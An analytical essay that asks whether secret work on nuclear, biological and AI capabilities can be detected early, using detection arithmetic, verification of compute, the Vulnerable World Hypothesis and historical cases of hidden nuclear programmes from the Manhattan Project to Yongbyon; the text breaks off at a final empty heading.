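# Whether dangerous technologies can be detected while they are still being developed

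## What the claim says and how a warning is judged

Nuclear and biological weapons can kill on a very large scale, and some governments and researchers expect that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do comparable harm. Building any of these usually takes months or years of deliberate work. This work requires materials, electricity and skilled people, so outsiders may be able to notice it before the product exists. US intelligence agencies call detecting such work early "technology warning". The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) describes a division of the Defense Intelligence Agency whose job was to warn, as early as possible, of technologies that could undermine American military superiority.

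The claim that outsiders can notice dangerous projects in this way could mean that targeted research (work aimed at producing a particular dangerous capability) leaves traces that expose it. It could also mean that research into detection makes such projects easier to find, because it yields better sensors and better ways of analysing records. Either can be true without the other. A project may emit a gas that no existing instrument can measure at a distance, and a better instrument is of little use against a project that emits almost nothing. What follows is mainly about whether targeted research exposes itself, but it also covers detection research wherever a detection method is assessed.

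A signature is a measurable trace of an activity, such as heat, a gas, a purchase or a job advertisement. For AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists infrared images of the heat from computing hardware, electricity use, customs records of key components and reports from employees or local residents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial records of chip rentals and hiring, and interviews with researchers. It suggests that open sources might reveal rule-breakers who make no effort to hide. A covert project, whose owners conceal its existence or purpose, is harder to detect.

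The word "targeted" also limits the claim. A laboratory that produces a dangerous capability by accident or as a by-product of ordinary work has no dangerous purpose for outsiders to infer beforehand, even if its work leaves many traces.

Detection research works against an opponent, since the owners of covert projects can improve their concealment too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats this as a race and models the chance of discovering a clandestine nuclear programme with an index of how far detection technology is ahead:

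chance of detection = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × index))

When neither side leads, the index is zero and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. It reaches 90 per cent only at an index of about 5.5. The paper chose the factor 0.4 to fit an official detection target of about 90 per cent, so the curve is an assumption about how detection improves, not evidence for it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, leave open whether current methods are weak against small data centres because of a fundamental limit or only because better methods have not yet been proposed. Practical work has begun nonetheless, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists FutureSafe, an early warning system for emerging technology risks, among its projects.

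### Fissile material and compute

Most of the traces come from whatever is scarce in a project. For a nuclear weapon, that is fissile material, here meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share for reactor fuel or weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines highly enriched uranium in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary as uranium containing 20 per cent or more uranium-235. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so producers make it by irradiating uranium fuel in a reactor.

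The IAEA also sets a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The difference between the two uranium figures gives an idea of how much industrial processing natural uranium needs before it can be used in a bomb.

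The scarce input for a powerful AI system is compute, meaning the computing work used to train or run the system, or the chips that do it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Koopmanschap and Barten put the electricity demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 megawatts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. But performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to the same paper, and at that pace a given amount of computing would need about a tenth of the electricity after five years.

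Training is the expensive step, but a developer can give away the resulting AI model by publishing its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this "open-weight" model. In a fact sheet on its policy report, the US government's telecommunications agency recommended supporting such models because they let small companies, researchers, non-profit organisations and individuals build on earlier work (NTIA, 2024). Later users of an open-weight model need not repeat the training, so they need not leave traces of it.

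### What "widely available" means

A warning should come before a technology is widely available. Wide availability is best defined by who can obtain the technology: one state, many states, or small groups. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that nine states possess them and that no non-state group is believed ever to have had them. He attributes this partly to treaties and partly to the several kilograms of fissile material that a bomb needs. Without that requirement, the world might have faced the "easy nukes" of his thought experiment. By contrast, the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, expects improvements in DNA synthesis to give small groups or even individuals capabilities that only governments and sophisticated laboratories once had. An AI model can pass from one company to the general public on the day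 its developer publishes the weights.

Bostrom points out that a technology can be harder to use and still threaten civilisation if a single use is more destructive, so the more damage it can do, the less it can spread before it becomes intolerable. He also distinguishes the danger posed by individuals, which grows with the number of people who have access, from the danger among powerful states, where a handful of owners may face strong incentives to strike first. A warning about a single state's programme therefore has a different deadline from a warning about a technique that hobbyists could copy.

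The gap between those deadlines may be short. The National Research Council observed that commercial investment leaves very little time between the first working use of an advanced technology and its sale as a cheap, common product, citing flat-panel displays and mobile phones. Unlike enriched uranium, both had enormous consumer markets, so the observation applies better to AI and biotechnology than to nuclear weapons.

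### Three tests of a useful warning

A warning is useful only if a trace exists, someone recognises what it means, and time remains to act.

Whether developing a technology leaves a trace depends mostly on physics and scale. A building full of chips gives off heat even if its owner wants to hide it, but a small enough one gives off no more than the buildings around it.

Recognition is harder, because much of the relevant equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and harmful uses. The National Research Council defined the term more narrowly, as technology with military value and enough commercial potential to sustain an industry. Under either definition, a buyer can have a legitimate reason for the purchase. The Council considered it fairly easy to list technologies that will matter militarily, far harder to pick out the few that would change the balance in an enemy's hands, and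 harder still to foresee what an adversary might build by combining several fields. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic latency and warning* reports that a panel of invited business experts thought knowing the people involved may help more than deep technical knowledge in recognising a technology's potential. This is only one panel's judgement, but it suggests that a satellite image alone will often be insufficient.

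The remaining test concerns warning time, the time between the moment outsiders recognise a dangerous project and the moment its product can be used or copied. Two years in which a photograph sits unexamined in an archive do not count towards it. For nuclear material the IAEA has put numbers on part of this interval. Its "conversion time" estimates how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb:

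| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. A less prepared state would take longer. Even so, a warning that arrives once the metal exists leaves little time for diplomacy, while one that arrives during construction of an enrichment plant may leave years.

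### Why rare projects are hard to find

Recognition is also difficult because dangerous projects are few and ordinary factories, laboratories and data centres are many, so most of what even a good test flags will be innocent. A false positive is an innocent activity that a test flags. The base rate is the share of dangerous projects among all candidates, before anyone looks at the evidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two. It is simplest in terms of odds:

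odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the site is dangerous, divided by the chance of seeing it if the site is innocent.

In an invented example, inspectors know that one of 1,000 candidate sites is the hidden site they are looking for. Their test always flags the real site but also flags 2 per cent of innocent ones. It therefore flags about 20 of the 999 innocent sites as well as the real one, so each of the 21 flagged sites has roughly a 5 per cent chance of being the real one. The formula gives the same result. It multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio, which is 100 per cent divided by 2 per cent, or 50. The new odds are 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20.

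This is a good result for some purposes. The inspectors have cut 1,000 candidates to 21 and can now look at each more closely. But it would be a very poor basis for an accusation or an air strike.

A second test of the same quality, independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 50 again. They become 2,500 to 999, and a site that both tests flag has about a 71 per cent chance of being the hidden one.

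How likely a warning is to be correct depends on the base rate. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the same arithmetic for software that detects AI-written essays. If 100 essays out of 10,000 are AI-written and the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones, it produces about 495 false positives, and about 16 per cent of its flags are correct. In a pool with a much larger share of AI-written essays, 95 per cent of the same software's flags are correct.

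The invented figure of 1,000 candidates is realistic for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With 20,000 candidates, the two tests together would flag about eight innocent sites, and the chance that a flagged site is the hidden one would drop from 71 to 11 per cent. Inspectors may also be unsure whether a hidden site exists. If they put the chance that one exists at one in ten, a site among the original 1,000 that both tests flag has only a 20 per cent chance of being the hidden one.

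The 71 per cent also requires the two tests to be independent, in the sense that an innocent site which sets off one is no more likely than other innocent sites to set off the other. Heat images and electricity records would probably fail this condition. A cryptocurrency mine consumes a great deal of power around the clock and gives it off as heat, so it could easily trigger both. The effect on the example is large:

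| Tests that flag the site | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is the real one |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20 | 5% |
| Two independent tests | 0.4 | 71% |
| Two tests, the second repeating half of the first one's false positives | 10 | 9% |
| Two tests with identical false positives | 20 | 5% |

*Honey authenticity*, a paper on the forensic testing of honey, describes a cautious rule of counting only one of two findings when they are strongly correlated. Evidence of a different kind, such as a purchase record or an informant's report, is more likely to add information.

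Adding indicators can increase false alerts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that watches 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 indicators chosen in advance is practically zero. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it produces about 226 false alerts in a city of one million innocent people. Correlated indicators raise the number further, because chance matches then cluster in the same individuals. Analysts face the same problem when they search a mass of data for suspicious combinations without first deciding which combinations count.

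The invented test never missed the real site, which is generous. Suppose instead that each test catches a hidden site only 70 per cent of the time. Inspectors who act only when two independent tests agree will find it 49 per cent of the time. If they act when either test flags a site, they will find it 91 per cent of the time, but they will also have to check about 40 innocent sites. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the same problem in medicine, where doctors often give a second test only to patients whose first result was positive. The patients a weak first test misses then never receive the better one.

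## Arguments that deliberate research shows itself, and where they fail

The argument that targeted research exposes itself rests on four premises:

1. Dangerous technologies come from deliberate search and not from chance.
2. The search needs scarce inputs, such as rare materials, special equipment or a great deal of electricity.
3. Outsiders can tell those inputs apart from civilian ones.
4. The first version of a technology is costly, and it comes before the cheap version that many people can copy.

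If all four conditions hold, an expensive and recognisable project should appear before the danger spreads. Scarce inputs leave a trace, which outsiders can recognise because the inputs differ from civilian ones. The time between the expensive version of the technology and the cheap one gives them warning. Because the search is deliberate, there is also a purpose to discover.

### Directed search

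*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) makes the best case that weapons come from deliberate search. Water molecules, for example, have an exponentially large number of possible arrangements, so billions of years of random mixing have tried only a minute fraction of them. Someone who understands water deeply can concentrate on the arrangements likely to cause trouble. This answers people who have dismissed "Ice-9", a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches, on the grounds that any simple way to destroy the world would already have done so by accident. Nielsen concludes that dangerous new weapons usually result from better understanding that directs a search.

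Nielsen does not infer from this that outsiders could detect the search. That conclusion needs the other premises, because a search that consists of thinking and a few cheap experiments leaves almost nothing to observe. His point even implies that a search becomes harder to detect as the researcher better understands where to look, because it then requires fewer experiments.

### Dangerous by-products

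Nielsen also writes "usually", which leaves room for important exceptions. In 2001, Australian researchers working on a way to control mouse populations published a result that alarmed biosecurity specialists. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that their modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the paper started a debate about whether such results should be published at all.

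The mousepox researchers worked openly and submitted their plans to reviewers, including the Australian government's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee, before the experiment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, they mentioned that a virus lethal to the exposed mice might result, although they thought this unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant. Ronald Jackson, one of the researchers, recalled that the reviewers raised no issues beyond routine containment. Even with the plans in front of them, the reviewers did not treat them as a warning, and an outsider with purchase records or satellite images would have known much less. Similar cases could arise elsewhere in biology. The introduction to *The mousepox experience* (2009), an interview with Jackson and his colleague Ian Ramshaw, mentions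 the view that all techniques in the life sciences may be inherently dual-use.

Anyone who wanted to turn a published result into a weapon would still have to start a second project, this time with a harmful purpose, and that project could leave traces of its own. The by-product objection rules out a warning before the discovery, but one might still come before the weapon is built. How much this helps depends on how much work remains once the discovery is public.

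General-purpose AI models make the objection harder to answer. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at computer security and could exploit previously unknown software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. A month earlier, the company had described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

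This is the developer's own account of its training, and "not explicitly" does not rule out a good deal of security-related material in the training data. Outside testing gives some confirmation of the abilities. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model the same month and found it more capable than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own.

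If Anthropic's account is right, an observer looking for a cyber-weapons project at the company could have found only a large effort to train a generally capable model. To get any warning in such a case, outsiders would have to examine every very large training run, whatever its stated purpose. Even then, they might learn that a more capable model was coming but not what it would be able to do.

### Scarce inputs and "easy nukes"

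Nuclear weapons offer the best evidence that a dangerous project needs scarce inputs. Nielsen estimates that electricity converted into explosive energy with perfect efficiency would cost about $50,000 per kilotonne of yield. An American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne, including development, so energy does not explain why nuclear weapons are expensive. Design is not the main obstacle either, since Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, spoke of a crude bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. That bomb would still need plutonium, and Nielsen considers it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium.

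AI chips are scarce in a similar sense, because analysts can compare the number produced with the number whose owners they know. Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. They expect that much of the remainder can be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for and set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is loose, since a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000. They consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but they do not rule one out.

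Data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help expose hidden data centres. Electricity may be a less dependable clue when the builder is a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state may be able to covertly generate enough power for a large data centre.

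All this depends on the technology happening to need something rare. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment removes that requirement. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom supposes that Szilard had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular arrangement.

In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, Leo Szilard discovers an easy way to make nuclear weapons. He would want to keep it secret, but he could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he and Albert Einstein convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason and some would work it out, while scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. The government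 could try to remove the materials instead, but metal is everywhere, and people would hide batteries before the police could collect them. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

The bomb-maker in this story buys nothing unusual, hires nobody and uses hardly any power, so outsiders could not notice the project from its inputs, and better sensors of heat or gas would not help. Nielsen sketches a similar danger that may be possible under real chemistry. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of coated magnesium grains, the inhabitants would know almost nothing about fire, yet anyone who understood the chemistry could start one that spread across the surface. He has made only basic checks of the idea, but it still works as an illustration because only the inhabitants' ignorance protects the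 planet.

Between these extremes, the size of a project is a poor guide to its danger. Bostrom doubts that civilisation would be at risk if it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one bulky nuclear device, but it would be if the same effort produced a biological agent able to kill billions.

Inputs can also become less scarce. Bostrom argues for discouraging research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant lowers the barriers to nuclear weapons. A smaller plant would also be harder to find.

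Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* finds a similar divide in historical attempts to ban technologies. Bans can succeed when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, but they tend to fail for "lightweight" technologies that people can develop in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but computer code was too easy to move across borders. None of the bans Sandberg reviews was completely effective. The pattern also comes from a modest number of cases in which demand and politics varied, so visibility is only one of several possible explanations.

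Bostrom offers three questions for judging whether surveillance could stop a given technology:

- How long does it take to deploy the technology destructively?
- How observable are the actions involved?
- Can observers distinguish them from behaviour that society does not want to prohibit?

He asks these questions about using a technology that already exists, but they apply equally well to developing one. The glass-and-battery bomb does badly on all three. An enrichment plant does much better on time and observability, since it is an industrial facility that takes a long time to build. It is less clear whether observers can distinguish it from permitted activity.

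### Dual-use inputs and strategic latency

Sandberg calls it lucky that nuclear weapons need rare substances, which states have to refine in expensive facilities that are unsuitable for other purposes. This is the strongest case for telling dangerous inputs from civilian ones, but it is only partly true, because enrichment plants also supply reactor fuel. In a discussion that the Wilson Center published, some participants described the weapons potential of civil nuclear power as a technical reality, because nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses. Looking for enrichment plants therefore narrows the search to a few sites, but finding one doesn't show whether its owner intends to build weapons.

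The discussion treated this as a special case of "strategic latency", meaning military potential that lies unused in civilian technology. The term comes from work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Blanken and Davis, in *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, apply it to emerging commercial technologies that could shape or disrupt international security. Zachary Davis later widened the definition to any technology, "new or old", at a panel hosted by SMA (2019), a US defence research programme. Diplomatic Courier's *Emerging Technologies Strategic Latency and China's Rapid Rush Towards Innovation* quotes a Livermore e-book that describes the potential for harm as often latent until an adversary puts the technology to military use.

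Latency makes detection difficult because civilian industry may already have bought the materials, built the plant and trained the staff. A government that decides to exploit them may need few new purchases, and the decisive event could be an order to an existing factory. Davis's wider definition makes the search even harder because, if old technologies count, much of industry becomes a candidate and the base rate falls.

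People can fail to recognize a dangerous technology even when they have complete access to the work. Sandberg describes how Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, spent part of the 1960s studying surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project. The censors had the full text and were looking for military secrets, so they were far better placed to recognize the danger than a foreign analyst studying a building from above.

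According to Sandberg, a technology's risks are easier to foresee when they follow from its defining features, as with nuclear weapons, whose power physicists could predict from the enormous difference in energy between nuclear and chemical reactions. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Radar-absorbing theory offered no such clue. Underground construction can also be hard to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some of the methods it reviews may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other underground projects.

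### When the costly version comes first

Bostrom gives the best arguments both for and against expecting a useful interval before a destructive technology becomes widely usable. In the favourable scenario, the technology is at first difficult to use and requires specialised equipment. For several years, perhaps only bioscience experts in one type of laboratory could exploit it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely would reduce the risk during this period and give governments time to prepare other countermeasures.

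Bostrom describes an unfavourable scenario in which an academic biology laboratory publishes an article in a leading journal, and a popular blogger explains how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. He writes that the lead time could be hours or days.

These scenarios are compatible. In the story of the blogger, expensive work may still have come first, as ordinary laboratory research that nobody treated as a threat because nobody intended one. A costly first version therefore gives warning only if someone recognises it as the first version of something dangerous. Even then, a rapid fall in the cost of copying it can leave much less time to respond.

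Bostrom adds that people might not generally recognize a danger until after the deadline for protecting against it. This could happen if people deny the danger, or if officials cannot explain it widely without revealing how to cause it.

### Better detectors and a map of dangers

Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. The protective technologies he wants to advance include those that make covert programmes for weapons of mass destruction easier to detect. Sandberg similarly counts trustworthy verification methods among safety technologies. He argues that a ban can fail if one country or company ignores it, whereas a single funder can get a useful detector built. But no detector would have helped the mousepox reviewers foresee what the experiment was going to produce.

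In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes identifying dangerous technologies before anyone builds them. He criticises Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, in which a destructive "black ball" comes up by bad luck. He argues that technologies develop through steps of testing and improvement, which engineers can usually justify by reference to related technologies. Researchers could therefore draw a "tech tree", like those in strategy games, showing which inventions depend on which others, and then assess the risks on each branch. He suggests using patent analysis, structured surveys of experts and computer simulations, which others have already combined to rank aerospace technologies.

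The criticism of Bostrom is a little unfair, because he himself suggests changing the urn model so that the balls' textures give clues to their colour and elastic bands connect some of the balls. He and his critic differ more in how much foresight they expect.

With a map, analysts would know in advance which combinations of equipment and skills to look for. Choosing indicators beforehand also avoids many of the chance matches that Pollanen warns about. Ćirković acknowledges the objection that the space of possible technologies may be too complex to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only tenuous links to existing knowledge. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, and cites Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. He concedes that such examples do not prove that the space can be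 mapped, but places the burden of proof on the sceptic.

That seems too generous to the proposal. Past mistakes about stars and aircraft are weak evidence about whether anyone can map inventions that do not yet exist, and ranking aerospace technologies is a much smaller task than finding unknown dangers. The mousepox researchers had a tiny part of such a map, since they had listed the lethal outcome as a possibility, but they still judged it unlikely. A detailed map could also help people who want to build what it shows. Nielsen observes that naming a dangerous possibility sometimes seems almost enough to bring it about, and he believes early warnings about AI inspired some founders of today's leading AI companies.

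### The dangers of surveillance

If a technology needs no scarce inputs, the remaining way to detect its development is to watch people. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officials review anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

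Bostrom also describes the dangers of such surveillance. It could protect despotic governments from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Building such a system makes oppression more likely even if the government leaves it unused. The system would also produce false positives, and Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He does not say whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh the harms.

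Ćirković objects that heavy surveillance might increase the number of people it is meant to catch. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example cannot show how large the effect would be, and Ćirković does not estimate it.

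Nielsen also thinks societies should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like the Panopticon, and he suspects there are other solutions. But he asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", meaning that it would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties, many kinds of privacy and most scientific work. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof only where appropriate. He finds it encouraging that designers have not yet tried many obvious improvements, since most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among people with different motives and often face no competition. He is also surprised by how little harm large technology companies and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know.

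His reply mainly poses a research question and leaves the details for later work. His impression of limited harm comes from institutions that mostly operate under elected governments, so it would not reassure someone who expects a worse government to inherit the system.

The objection has less force where a scarce input exists, because governments can monitor the input and leave most people alone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could offer DNA synthesis as a service, so that individuals would not own the machines. Inspectors would then have to watch only those companies and their orders, not private homes.

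## How secret nuclear weapons programmes were found

Nuclear weapons require fissile material, the best-known example of a scarce input, so a secret nuclear programme should be among the easiest dangerous projects to notice. Testing this against past cases requires knowing when the work began, what first revealed it, when outsiders understood it and how far it then was from a weapon. The date when outsiders understood it is the least certain, because intelligence agencies often keep what they knew secret for decades and may have recognised a site before the public heard of it.

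### The main cases

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, left many kinds of traces. The US Army took charge in 1942, and the project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Soviet intelligence learned of the work as early as autumn 1941, when a source in London passed on the British conclusion that a uranium bomb was feasible. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, handed over a description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before its first test. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had separately inferred a secret project from the absence of papers on nuclear fission in scientific journals. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* attributes Soviet knowledge of the project's outlines and many sensitive details to people connected with the American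 programme.

German intelligence learned almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. On 6 August 1945, ten German nuclear scientists held by the British in a bugged country house heard on the radio that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist among them, at first refused to believe it. Germany and the Soviet Union could have looked for the same factories and purchases, but only the Soviet Union had informants inside the project. A project of that size would be harder to hide today because governments now have satellites.

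The historian Vince Houghton argues that American intelligence succeeded against Germany because one general, Leslie Groves, controlled the whole effort, and failed against the Soviet Union because it lacked such control, according to Jackson's summary of his book in *Book Review Roundtable*. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied. In July 1949 the official estimate gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month.

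With French help, Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in about 1958. American U-2 spy planes photographed the site that year. An Israeli official told the US ambassador that it was a textile plant, and officials in Washington did not establish what it was until December 1960, after an American nuclear engineer had visited Israel and reported his suspicions. Historians generally date Israel's first usable devices to 1967, so Washington had more than six years of warning but did not prevent them. American scientists toured Dimona several times in those years without finding the underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

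In January 1961 an American intelligence committee completed a post-mortem on its failure to spot the Israeli programme in time. The committee called for more collection, better sharing between agencies and more reporting on the political motives of countries that might seek nuclear weapons, according to the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, a study of US estimates. Arms Control Wonk's *Failures of Intelligence* (2014) treats missed nuclear programmes as part of a more general failure to put scattered evidence together, which secrecy between departments makes worse.

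Argentina hid an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, from about 1978. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of declassified American, British and West German assessments, describes how British analysts judged Argentina's intentions fairly well in 1979 and 1980 without knowing that the plant existed. Argentina's president announced the plant in November 1983, three years before it first enriched any uranium. In a 1985 paper, the CIA claimed to have known of the plant since 1981, although its earlier assessments had not mentioned it. A former Argentine official's account may explain this discrepancy. He recalled that the nuclear attaché at the US embassy asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything before the attaché arrived. According to the study, the uranium was more likely meant for naval propulsion than for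 bombs, so although Argentina concealed the plant successfully, it probably had no weapons project.

Failing to detect Iraq's programme was more dangerous. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb. They relied heavily on electromagnetic enrichment, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve than the rest, so a separate collector can catch it. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and abandoned it as inefficient. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it, and Iraq could make many of the parts at home.

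On the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, the US target list contained two Iraqi nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty. An Iraqi defector described the country's electromagnetic uranium enrichment programme in spring 1991, and in June inspectors photographed its equipment on trucks leaving a military base while guards fired into the air. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) states that the IAEA and Western intelligence agencies did not know about the programme until the end of the war.

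Many observers then concluded that Iraq had been months from a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA estimated that Iraq could have built one with its own fissile material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that date is too early. Iraq had spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. A crash effort to build a single bomb from French and Russian reactor fuel also made almost no progress. Whichever estimate is closer, detection failed badly, because outsiders discovered the programme only after it had run for about nine years and Iraq had lost a war fought for other reasons.

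Iran's nuclear programme dates from the mid-1980s, and Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2000. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group announced that Natanz was a secret nuclear site. Where the group got its information remains disputed. In December, independent analysts used satellite images to identify the site as a probable enrichment plant, and in February 2003 IAEA inspectors saw the centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium.

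By about 2007, Iran was building a smaller plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. In September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA about it, and days later the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. Their officials said they had been watching the site for years. Fordow was not yet enriching uranium, so this warning came at an earlier stage than most.

Syria started work on a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was for, partly because its builders had disguised its shape. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, which showed the reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September, before it had started running. When American officials published the evidence in 2008, they had little confidence that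 the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant that could extract plutonium from its fuel.

In November 2010, North Korea voluntarily showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern enrichment plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. His hosts said that it held 2,000 centrifuges and that construction had begun in April 2009, the month in which North Korea expelled international inspectors. Most foreign specialists doubted that the country could have developed the technology so quickly and suspected that it had an older plant elsewhere. Satellite images had shown the building at Yongbyon but not the centrifuges inside.

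| Project | Work began | What first revealed it | When outsiders understood it | Distance from a weapon at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, seen from Moscow | 1942, after earlier British work | Informants | 1941 to 1945 | Up to four years |
| Manhattan Project, seen from Berlin | 1942 | News of Hiroshima | August 1945 | Weapon already in use |
| Dimona, Israel | About 1958 | Aerial photographs, then a visitor | December 1960 | Six to seven years |
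| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | About 1978 | The president's announcement | 1983, possibly 1981 | Probably no weapon planned |
| Electromagnetic enrichment, Iraq | About 1982 | A defector, then inspectors | Mid-1991 | Three years or more |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | An exile group | Late 2002 to early 2003 | Years; plant unfinished |
| Fordow, Iran | By about 2007 | Foreign intelligence | By September 2009 | Plant not yet running |
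| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Photographs from inside | Spring 2007 | Reactor not yet running |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | By 2009 | An invitation to visitors | November 2010 | Bomb tests in 2006 and 2009 |

Aircraft or satellites photographed the buildings at Dimona, Al Kibar and Yongbyon before anyone could identify them. A visitor, stolen photographs or the government itself later revealed what they were for. Large plants did leave visible traces, as the argument from scarce inputs predicts, but identifying them usually depended on evidence gathered closer to the work than overhead images.

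### What inspectors have caught

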